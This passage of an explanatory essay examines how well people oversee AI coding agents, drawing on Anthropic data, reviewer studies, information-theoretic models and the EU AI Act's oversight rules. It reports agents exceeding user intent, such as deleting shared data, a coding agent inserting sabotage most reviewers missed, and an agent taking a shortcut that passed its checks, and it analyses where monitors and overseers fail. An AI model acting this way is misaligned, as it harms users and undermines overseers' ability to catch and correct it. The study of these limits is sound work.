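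The check does worse on less obvious cases. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tried it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

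Anthropic was testing its own product, but there is also some independent evidence. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring system warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about security. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests. If the download tool secretly steals data, the command still looks routine, so a careful human reviewer would probably approve it too.

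### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of plans. Unlike the testers' results, these rates come from real projects, but nobody knows which of the commands or plans were bad. A 97% approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer, if 3% of commands were harmful, or from someone who clicked "approve" almost every time without reading.

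The 97% figure also leaves out commands that never produce a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any script in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off entirely. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, experienced users give the agent more autonomy than new users.

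The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that it matters whether a person reviews one command, a plan or a finished piece of work. Long and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that a single user task leads to roughly 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analyzed, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the execution decisions. Permission prompts therefore mostly cover details that people have chosen to leave to the agent, while reviewing a plan lets them check whether the agent has understood what they want.

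Some rejections are a matter of taste, so people don't necessarily catch more faults in plans than in commands. A good plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. A developer might approve a plan to "remove branches that are no longer needed" without learning that the agent will delete them from the shared server. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. To find out whether reviewing plans or commands works better, someone would have to plant the same fault in both.

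### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic check in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately rated how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

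Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm of severity 7 or more, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in. Anthropic still recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to live systems, and users may prefer it for riskier projects. If they do, manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands better than the check did.

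The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, if each mode produced 6 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Neither figure is the risk in an ordinary session, since most sessions aren't flagged.

### Finished code that looks right

People reviewing finished work have more to go on than when they review a single command, and they can test the work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of 36 people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, and in two it had a defect that made an automatic test fail. In the other two, the code passed the test but had a "silent" defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers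 told participants beforehand that the test covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a study with different defects could easily have produced a very different average. The rate also rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

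People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

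Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch didn't distinguish people who fixed a defect from those who missed it, and eye movements didn't do so reliably. The clearest signs were how long people spent on a task and how much of that time they weren't typing. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, and a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed it. They may have spent some of the extra time repairing the code after finding the defect, so this doesn't show that slowing reviewers down would help them catch more.

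Seeing a failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. Participants also improved after seeing their results from the first half of the study, fixing 28% of the silent defects in that half and 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because everyone got the feedback.

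A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, probably far more than most developers would expect in real work. Baggage screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of code reviewers, they would miss a larger share of silent defects in ordinary work than they did in these tasks.

Making an agent's work easier to read may raise overseers' confidence more than their accuracy. In experiments from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in the record of an agent's actions faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. The participants all worked for one large technology firm and had used agents before.

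### Doubling the amount of code

Laboratory studies last an hour or two, so they can't show how code review changes when a whole company produces more code for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before the author merges it into the product.

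The company reached the goal after ten months. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the share of changes that the company later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. It would be easy to conclude that reviewers had coped with twice the work, but they were doing a different kind of review by then:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
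| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

After the change, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, so the number without human review grew to about nine times its earlier level.

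The median reviewer continued to write comments on about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This looks like a limit on careful review, with quick approvals absorbing the extra work. It could also reflect priorities, since the company had set a target for producing code and may not have rewarded people for reviewing it. Reviewers may also have read some changes carefully without commenting.

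The steady revert rate is only weak evidence that quality held up. Someone has to notice a defect before they can revert the change that caused it, and fewer people were looking. Developers may also repair a defect with another change instead of undoing the first one, or leave it for years. He and colleagues found no sign that developers fixed bugs more often in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, but they couldn't see which files the fixes affected. They say their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

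Even if quality did hold up, human reviewers might not be the reason. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults, or the AI tools may have made fewer of them. The revert rate measures the whole system of authors, tools, tests and reviewers, so it can't show how much the people in it could oversee.

### What overseers have to do besides approving

A reviewer who checks only the final result can miss a fault in how the agent got there. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed.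 The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had done the work.

The same laboratory found errors that are even harder to see. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label in a video of a walking fly can be one frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

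Passi and Singh, who work with the research institute Data & Society, argue that an overseer needs knowledge, observation and control as well as the ability to intervene. A developer supervising an agent would need to know what kinds of mistakes it tends to make, see what it has done so far, and be able to limit which files and systems it can reach. An "approve" button lets the developer intervene, but it is of little use without the other three.

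Much of this work happens before or after approval. Beforehand, an overseer can set limits and explain the task more fully. Afterwards, they can reconstruct what the agent did, which may take far longer than reading the answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was just two cities, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to produce it. An adult reading at a typical speed would take about half an hour to read them all.

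People who know what to look for can sometimes avoid reading everything. The laboratory's lead researcher checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes a few seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. It wouldn't reveal labels that are off by one frame, because the legs would still alternate. An expert's oversight capacity may be much higher than a novice's for some faults and no higher for others.

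These cases come from one laboratory, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. Passi also co-wrote a paper with Mitchell and Ghosh that makes a broader argument from published research. They point out that the person overseeing an agent is usually also the person who wants the task finished, and has to pursue that goal while judging each action as an expert would, keeping track of the agent's plan and anticipating what could go wrong.

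They also argue that using agents gradually weakens the skills needed to oversee them, because people get less practice doing the work themselves. If companies use approvals to train future agents, careless approvals could teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the problem worse.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people using chatbots for other tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who often delegated work to agents fixed about as many silent defects as people who rarely did. Their study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people for years.

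### Tiredness from overseeing AI

Overseeing AI also seems to be tiring. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard Business Review article, reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Most of the article's authors work for Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. According to Fortune (2026), respondents whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

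The survey also asked people whether using or overseeing AI tools had ever exceeded their cognitive capacity and left them mentally fatigued. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said yes. The figure was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro, a technology news site.

The question's wording makes these answers hard to interpret. Someone who spent a long day rewriting documents with a chatbot could say yes without having overseen anything. An accurate answer also requires people to notice when they have exceeded their cognitive capacity, which the confident participants in the coding study apparently couldn't do. And because the question asks whether this has ever happened, a yes could mean one bad afternoon or months of exhaustion.

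In one survey, people who used up to three AI tools reported that their productivity had risen, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. This isn't a limit of three agents per person, because a tool could be anything from a spelling assistant to a fleet of agents. The survey also took place at a single time, so it can't show that using a fourth tool made anyone less productive. People who were already struggling with their workload may have tried more tools.

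These answers about fatigue don't measure how many faults the workers missed, and a tired reviewer may catch more than a relaxed one who isn't checking. Companies still have good reason to ask about fatigue, because it matters in itself.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

No experiment published in 2026 seems to have found a general limit on how many AI agents one person can supervise. In the closest study, Long and colleagues tested a tool for managing several coding agents at once. Sixteen developers at Microsoft worked on two small projects for 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without it. Each project had six tasks, and the developers chose how many agents to run.

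Participants ran an average of 3.3 agents at their busiest moment with the tool and 2.3 without it. They also completed tasks 63% faster with the tool, and said they would be comfortable supervising 4.0 agents in future, compared with 2.6 without it. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents when something went wrong.

These numbers measure how many agents people chose to run, not how many they could oversee. The developers didn't have to review the code, and the researchers didn't count how many faults the developers caught. Most developers finished all six tasks with the tool, so they might have run more agents with more work to do.

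The numbers are similar to what experienced developers already do. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 of them and found that running three agents at a time was most common. The developers often started another agent because they had nothing to do while the first one was working. That is a sensible use of spare time, but having time to start another agent doesn't mean they have checked what the first one did.

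A person can't read everything that even one busy agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads about 5. At those speeds, a person reading continuously could keep up with an agent only if it wrote for less than about a sixth of the time. Anyone supervising three busy agents therefore has to skip some of the output, and the supervisor's hit rate depends on how well they choose what to skip.

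Researchers have varied the number of machines more systematically with drones. In one of the experiments in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), 18 people supervised swarms that changed in size between 8 and 24 drones. Compared with when the swarm's size had stayed constant, people generally reported the same or lower workload after it grew, and the same or higher workload after it shrank. The workload score for a given number of drones therefore depends on how many the person was supervising before. Someone supervising 16 drones might find it harder if they had just supervised 24 than if they had just supervised 8.

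The size of each agent's task also affects how many agents a person can supervise. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of whom worked for the same technology company, gave their agents relatively small tasks, which they could check afterwards without watching the agent work. Someone who can comfortably check five small changes at the end of the day may not be able to supervise even two agents that work for hours, because a mistake in the first few minutes may have affected all the later work by the time the agent finishes.

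## Can oversight of AI be expressed in bits?

Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second seems to give an overseer a daily budget. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so:

10 bits/s × 28,800 s = 288,000 bits

How much oversight 288,000 bits a day allows depends on what we count. Suppose the overseer has to read everything an agent writes. At 1 bit per character and 5 characters per word, 288,000 bits is about 58,000 words. If a typical coding task produces 3,200 words and 12 actions, the overseer can cover 18 tasks a day, or about 216 actions.

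Now suppose the overseer only has to say whether each action is good or bad, and one action in 1,000 is bad. The entropy is then 0.0114 bits per action, so the same budget covers about 25 million actions a day, or nearly 900 a second, which is faster than anyone could judge them.

The larger answer measures the information needed to report the bad actions once they are known. Shannon considered an observer who can see both a message and the garbled copy that arrives, and who sends corrections over a separate line. He proved that the line needs only enough capacity to remove the receiver's remaining uncertainty. Similarly, someone who already knew which of the 25 million actions were bad could report all 25,000 of them in 288,000 bits, or about 11 bits each. This calculation leaves out the work of finding the bad actions, which is the overseer's job.

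### How many bits does a verdict carry?

We can measure how much information a reviewer's verdicts supply rather than choose a budget. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The calculation also requires their false-alarm rate, which is unknown. We can substitute 3%, the share of permission prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. This is only an assumption, because those users were different people doing different tasks, and some of the commands they refused may have been bad.

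Mutual information is the same in both directions, so we can calculate it as the amount by which knowing the truth reduces uncertainty about the verdict:

I = H(verdict) − H(verdict | truth)

If half of the actions are bad, the reviewer stops 8.3% of all actions, the average of 13.6% for bad actions and 3% for good ones. A verdict with those odds has an entropy of 0.413 bits. The remaining uncertainty about the verdict is 0.574 bits if we know the action is bad and 0.194 bits if we know it is good. The average of these is 0.384 bits, so the verdict carries 0.413 − 0.384 = 0.029 bits of information about whether the action is bad.

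The same steps give these results for rarer faults:

| Share of actions that are bad | Uncertainty per action | Information in each verdict | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.029 bits | 2.9% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 0.0015 bits | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 bits | 0.00015 bits | 1.3% |

If one action in 1,000 is bad, a developer who answers 200 prompts a day would take about a month to supply one bit of information. A refusal raises the probability that the action is bad from 0.1% to only about 0.45%.

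The information in each verdict depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. If the testers refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, each verdict would carry 0.058 bits when half of the actions are bad and 0.00047 bits when one in 1,000 is.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on how much each error costs. In a million commands, 1,000 of them bad, this reviewer catches 136 bad ones and wrongly stops about 30,000 good ones. If each wrongly stopped command costs $1, those errors cost about $30,000. Catching the 136 bad commands prevents $13.6 million of damage if each would do $100,000 of damage, but only $1,360 if each would do $10. Each verdict carries 0.00015 bits in both cases.

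Two reviewers can supply the same number of bits while making opposite mistakes. When half of the actions are bad, someone who stops 97% of the bad actions and 86.4% of the good ones also supplies 0.029 bits per verdict, but blocking that many good actions would make the agent almost useless.

### Treating review as a channel

Several researchers have recently tried to build a mathematical theory of oversight from these ideas. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, models an AI agent and its reviewer as a single noisy channel, called a governed delegation channel. Each task is a binary input, and the agent gets some share of them wrong. A reviewer checks a share B of the outputs and corrects a share c of the errors in them. Write ε₀ for the error rate without review, ε₁ for the lower error rate with review, and H(ε) for the entropy of an event with probability ε. The channel's capacity in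 bits per task is:

C = (1 − B) × [1 − H(ε₀)] + B × [1 − H(ε₁)]

Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time and the reviewer corrects 70% of the errors in the tasks they check. Checking every task lowers the error rate from 20% to 6%, which raises the capacity from 0.28 bits per task to 0.67. If the reviewer checks half of the tasks, the capacity is about 0.48. If they check half but correct 13.6% of the errors, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it is about 0.31.

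Azevedo proves the formula for reviewers who choose tasks at random, without regard to their content, and record which ones they checked. The proof also requires errors on different tasks to be independent. Reaching this capacity with almost no errors takes long error-correcting codes, which ordinary code review doesn't use.

The result doesn't measure the reviewer's capacity. Even with no reviewer, 0.28 bits per task get through, because the agent is usually right. The model also leaves out false alarms, so the reviewer never makes a correct output wrong. The catch rate stays the same regardless of workload, so the best policy is always to use the whole review budget. Real reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as their workload grows.

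The most useful part of the paper doesn't need bits. Suppose a company wants 80% of its outputs to be correct, its agent is right 55% of the time, and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors they check. The reviewer then has to check at least 85% of the outputs:

(0.80 − 0.55) / (0.45 × 0.65) = 0.85

With a catch rate of 13.6%, checking every output would raise quality only to 61%. More review of the same kind won't be enough, so the company needs a better agent or a better way of reviewing.

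Azevedo also warns that good review can hide a weak agent. If an agent is right 67% of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, the delivered work is 90% correct. A manager who sees only the 90% may give the agent more freedom than its own accuracy justifies. Recording the results before and after correction avoids this.

A second part of the theory tries to measure a workflow's complexity in bits. Azevedo adds up the entropy of an agent's choices about routes, tools and timing, and estimates that each bit lowers quality by about 0.02. A system that could reach a quality of 0.80 but needs only 0.50 could tolerate 15 bits, such as 15 independent choices between two equally likely routes. The 0.02 estimate comes from simulations and applies only near a particular way of working. The entropy measure also doesn't distinguish harmless choices from dangerous ones.

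### Does an overseer need as much variety as the agents?

Another approach starts from the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published in the 1950s. Ashby worked on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of disturbances, V(R) is the variety of responses available to the controller, and K is the variety the system absorbs without any response. V(E) is the variety left in the outcomes, which a good controller keeps small.

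Suppose an agent can go wrong in eight equally likely ways, each with its own remedy, which gives 3 bits of variety. A developer who can only approve or reject has 1 bit of variety in their responses, so at least 2 bits, or four different outcomes, remain. If automatic backups remove another bit, the minimum falls to 1 bit.

Principia Cybernetica Web points out that a controller doesn't always need at least as much variety as the disturbances, although people often state the law in this stronger form. For example, a bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movements, but this is usually enough for it to find food and avoid many different poisons.

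An overseer may be in a similar position. If stopping the agent is safe, one "stop" button can deal with all eight kinds of fault. The hard part is recognising when to press it, and counting the available responses doesn't measure that difficulty.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply the law to companies that use many AI agents. They argue that the variety of the agents' behaviour grows rapidly with the number of agents and tools, while a person's variety is fixed, so unaided human oversight fails mathematically. Their condition for adequate oversight is:

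H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

Here H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system.

This condition can never fail. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which also equals H(O) − H(O | A). Since H(O | A) can't be negative, the right-hand side can't exceed H(O). The inequality therefore holds for any two quantities with countably many values and finite entropies, even if O is unrelated to A.

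Three overseers of an agent with eight equally likely behaviours show the problem:

| Overseer | H(O) | H(A) − H(A given O) | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | Yes |
| Identifies every behaviour correctly | 3 bits | 3 bits | Yes |

An overseer can fail the condition only if someone sets a limit on how much uncertainty may remain. If at most 1 bit may remain about which of the eight behaviours occurred, H(O) must be at least 2 bits. The overseer who approves everything would then fail. But an overseer who tossed two coins for every action would pass, so this is a minimum requirement, and meeting it doesn't show that oversight is adequate.

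Telukunta and colleagues also propose a second condition, which can fail:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

G is the gain from tools that help the overseer, such as automatic sorting and summaries. The paper says a company should calculate the agents' peak variety and refuse to deploy them if the condition isn't met. This could be a real test, but the paper introduces it without a unit or a value for a person's variety.

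The gain that the tools must provide depends heavily on the unit used to measure variety. Suppose the agents have 1,024 possible behaviours and a person can tell 32 apart. If variety is the number of behaviours, the tools must provide a 32-fold gain. If variety is measured in bits, the agents have 10 bits and the person has 5, so a twofold gain is enough.

A high gain could also be misleading. A summary can't contain more information about an action than the full record it comes from (the data-processing inequality). It can make the important information easier to find, but if it leaves that information out, the developer covers more work with less chance of noticing a fault.

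The law is more convincing as a qualitative argument. Telukunta and colleagues point out that a company that makes agents easier to deploy will need more oversight as their number grows, because the agents can interfere with each other. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that a single audit is the wrong kind of oversight for agents that keep choosing new courses of action. It describes this as an application of the law, not an information-theoretic proof, which seems the right level of confidence.

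### Limits on what AI can learn from human feedback

People also oversee AI systems by giving feedback during training, for example by choosing the better of two answers. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models this feedback as a two-step channel. A person first turns what they value into a judgement, then expresses the judgement as a rating or a comment. The whole channel can carry no more information than its narrower step, since the second step can't recover information lost in the first.

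Cao uses a standard theorem, Fano's inequality, to calculate the lowest possible error. In the simplest case, the person wants one of M equally likely things, and the system is either right or wrong about which. If the feedback carries at most C bits, then:

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

Suppose the person could want any of 1,024 things, which is 10 bits of uncertainty, and their feedback carries 4 bits. The system must then be wrong at least half the time. With the same feedback and about a million possibilities, or 20 bits, it must be wrong at least 75% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% with 1,024 possibilities would take at least 8 bits of feedback.

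Cao emphasises that more training data can't lower this limit. This is true in the model, where each example has its own target and the person gives feedback on it once. But the limit can change if the target stays the same while someone asks further questions, as often happens when a developer stays in conversation with an agent. Three answers of 4 bits each could carry up to 12 bits, which might be enough to identify one of 1,024 possibilities.

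In this model, Cao calculates capacity for a particular set of possible targets and their probabilities, so the same person may have a different capacity on a new task. Cao gives no measured value and lists measuring capacity as a priority for future work.

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, claims more broadly that a system that learns only from human feedback will always keep some error, however large it is and however much data it has. The main theorem shows less than this. One of its assumptions is that the system that best fits the feedback performs worse on the real task than the best possible system. The theorem concludes that training towards the feedback leaves an error at least as large as that gap. This follows, but the assumption already contains the important part of the conclusion.

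A separate, more informative theorem in the paper, based on rate-distortion theory, shows that a system can't reach the lowest achievable error if human feedback carries fewer bits than the task requires at that error. Applying the theorem still requires knowing how many bits the feedback carries.

The experiments don't establish an error floor caused by people. They tested whether small models trained on recorded human preferences could pick the preferred answer from a pair. Models trained only on those preferences were right 40% to 44% of the time in the main comparison, and adding scores from another AI model raised this to between 44% and 47%. Random guessing would give 50%. The largest model was also still improving with more data, from 35% with 2,000 examples to 46% with 16,000. Results below chance suggest a problem with the models or the test, and provide little evidence about a limit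 on human supervision.

Rodriguez Dominguez's more useful point is that the limit applies only when everything the system learns about the task comes through people. In a test with school mathematics problems, a scoring model that stood in for human judgement preferred the correct answer 70% of the time. Adding a signal that showed which answer was correct necessarily raised this to 100%, but the result illustrates why running a program can help someone review its code. The extra check helps only with faults it can detect. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, for example, passed the automatic test.

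### Counting bits per hour

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, asks a question closer to the one companies have, which is how much human work an agent saves for each hour a person spends on it:

leverage = human work saved / (planning time + interruption time + review time)

Suppose an agent saves a developer 4 hours of work. The developer spends 10 minutes explaining the task, 6 minutes answering questions and 14 minutes reviewing the result. The leverage is 4 hours divided by 30 minutes, or 8.

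Loosmore then breaks these times down by dividing the amount of information that has to pass between the person and the agent by the rate, in bits per hour, at which it can pass. The rate differs by direction, because speaking or typing limits how fast a person can explain a task, while reading and looking limit how fast they can take in the agent's work. A developer who explains too little at the start has to supply the missing information later, through interruptions or corrections.

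As agents come to remember more about a person's projects, Loosmore expects the time for interruptions and review to approach zero. Only the time to explain what is new about a task would remain, which gives this upper limit:

maximum leverage = human work saved × rate of human input / new information in the task

Suppose the task contains 7,200 bits of new information. Loosmore puts the limit for speech at about 20 bits per second, without citing a source. At that rate, explaining the task would take 6 minutes, for a maximum leverage of 40. Bergey and DeDeo's 13.2 bits per second for conversation would lower the maximum leverage to 26, and the 39 bits per second in Zheng and Meister's list would raise it to 78. The 7,200 bits is also an invented figure, because nobody has a method for measuring how much of a task is new. Loosmore acknowledges this and leaves open how to decide which bits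 are useful.

Leverage doesn't measure oversight in any case. If the developer in the example skipped the 14-minute review, leverage would rise from 8 to 15. Loosmore's formula assumes the task succeeds, so it doesn't count the faults the review would have caught.

The framework leads to a good experiment. Loosmore predicts that letting people dictate instructions will save the most time in planning, while giving them a clearer display of the agent's work will save the most time in review. Researchers could test this by timing both stages. They could also plant faults to check whether people still catch them when they review faster.

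### Limiting what the overseer sees

An older proposal, which AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes in *Universality and security amplification*, uses something like bits to restrict the overseer's input. The concern is that a manipulative message, such as a clever but misleading argument, might persuade even a careful overseer to stop cooperating. Adding more overseers wouldn't help if the same message worked on all of them.

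Christiano suggests never letting a single overseer see a message complex enough to do this. A group of overseers would split a large question into smaller ones, and each would see only a small piece. Other researchers call such a person a low-bandwidth overseer.

Christiano defines a question's complexity as −log μ, where μ is the probability that an imagined random process generates the question. Halving the probability adds 1 bit. "When did the Spanish flu start?" is fairly simple, because it could come up while answering many larger questions. If each question splits into 16 parts, a part is guaranteed to be simpler than the original question only if it leaves out about 5 bits of information about it. Christiano expects someone to find a better definition.

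The proposal works only if the simplest questions are safe. Christiano estimates that ten people could write about 2 million test questions a year, and that deliberately looking for dangerous ones would make the search at least ten times as effective. Testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions therefore seems feasible. He would feel fairly safe if there were only 10⁸ possible questions an overseer could see, and fairly unsafe if there were 10³⁰. If all the questions are equally likely, these numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, or roughly 5 and 20 words of English at 1 bit per character.

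These limits are guesses about how much text it takes to manipulate a person, and Christiano doesn't report a search that tested them. They aren't based on how fast people think, since at 10 bits per second a person could take in 27 bits in under three seconds.

The restriction also has drawbacks. Christiano's example is that a translation will be worse if no overseer may read a whole sentence. Some faults would be harder to catch for the same reason. An overseer who saw only the command to delete old branches couldn't tell that the user meant the copies on their own machine. Another overseer would have to ask what the user meant, and the group would have to combine the answers correctly. Christiano treats it as an open question whether groups can do this for difficult tasks.

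### What the theorems leave to measurement

The sound results in these papers show what is impossible at a given feedback capacity. If feedback carries 4 bits and a task requires 10, no training method can supply the missing 6. But someone still has to determine how many bits the feedback carries. The table lists the inputs that must come from outside each model and the evidence each paper offers.

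| Model | What someone has to supply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Azevedo | The reviewer's catch rate and the share of work they can check | Simulations and a reconstructed workflow of 2,400 items |
| Telukunta and colleagues | A person's variety and the gain from tools | Surveys of public records on agent failures, tools and deployments |
| Cao | The capacity of a person's judgement and of their feedback | Mathematical proofs |
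| Rodriguez Dominguez | The information that human feedback carries about the real task | Recorded preferences, artificial tasks, and mathematics and coding problems |
| Loosmore | Rates of useful information and the new information in each task | A proposed experiment |

None of this evidence measures how many faults a person catches as the amount of work increases. Azevedo's simulations, for example, use the model's assumptions, so they can check the algebra but not whether real reviewers behave as the model assumes.

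A limit in bits is most reliable when a system's design sets it, as in a permission prompt with two buttons. If an agent needs a developer to choose one of eight equally likely plans, it has to ask at least three yes-or-no questions on average, even if the developer is well practiced.

The buttons set only an upper limit, though, and no theorem could have predicted how far below it Anthropic's testers would fall.

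## How can a claim about one person's oversight capacity be tested?

Companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems in the European Union will soon need to show that people can oversee those systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component of certain products.

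The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't limit how many systems or decisions one person may oversee. Its only number concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. (There are some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.)

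These rules won't apply until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. A draft standard on human oversight came out in August 2026. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, includes clauses on overload and on testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The DIN comment period ran until October, so the requirements could still change.

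Two recent official guides don't give a number either. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), generally recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, but doesn't say how many one person can validate. The EU data protection supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (EDPS, 2026) includes a question on whether each operator has a maximum workload per shift, but leaves the maximum to the organisation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk.

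Article 14 may not cover a developer's coding agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Article 14 is more likely to cover an agent that ranks job applicants.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight is effective. An auditor could use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could measure whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs. A checklist takes much less work, but having a button doesn't guarantee that people will use it when they should. Anthropic's testers had a working button for refusing commands and still approved most of the dangerous ones. Langer and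 colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

### Running the test

Suppose a company wants to test the claim that one developer can supervise six coding agents. It first has to decide which faults matter and what share of them the developer must catch. For example, it might count deleting shared data and sending private data outside the company as faults, and require the developer to catch 80% of them while stopping no more than 5% of harmless actions. If some faults are much worse than others, they need their own standard. Otherwise the developer could reach 80% by catching all the minor faults and missing the few disastrous ones.

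Next, the company plants known faults in the agents' work. Real incidents are a good source, because invented faults may be too obvious. The company can tell the developers that it runs such tests, but not when a planted fault will appear or what it will look like.

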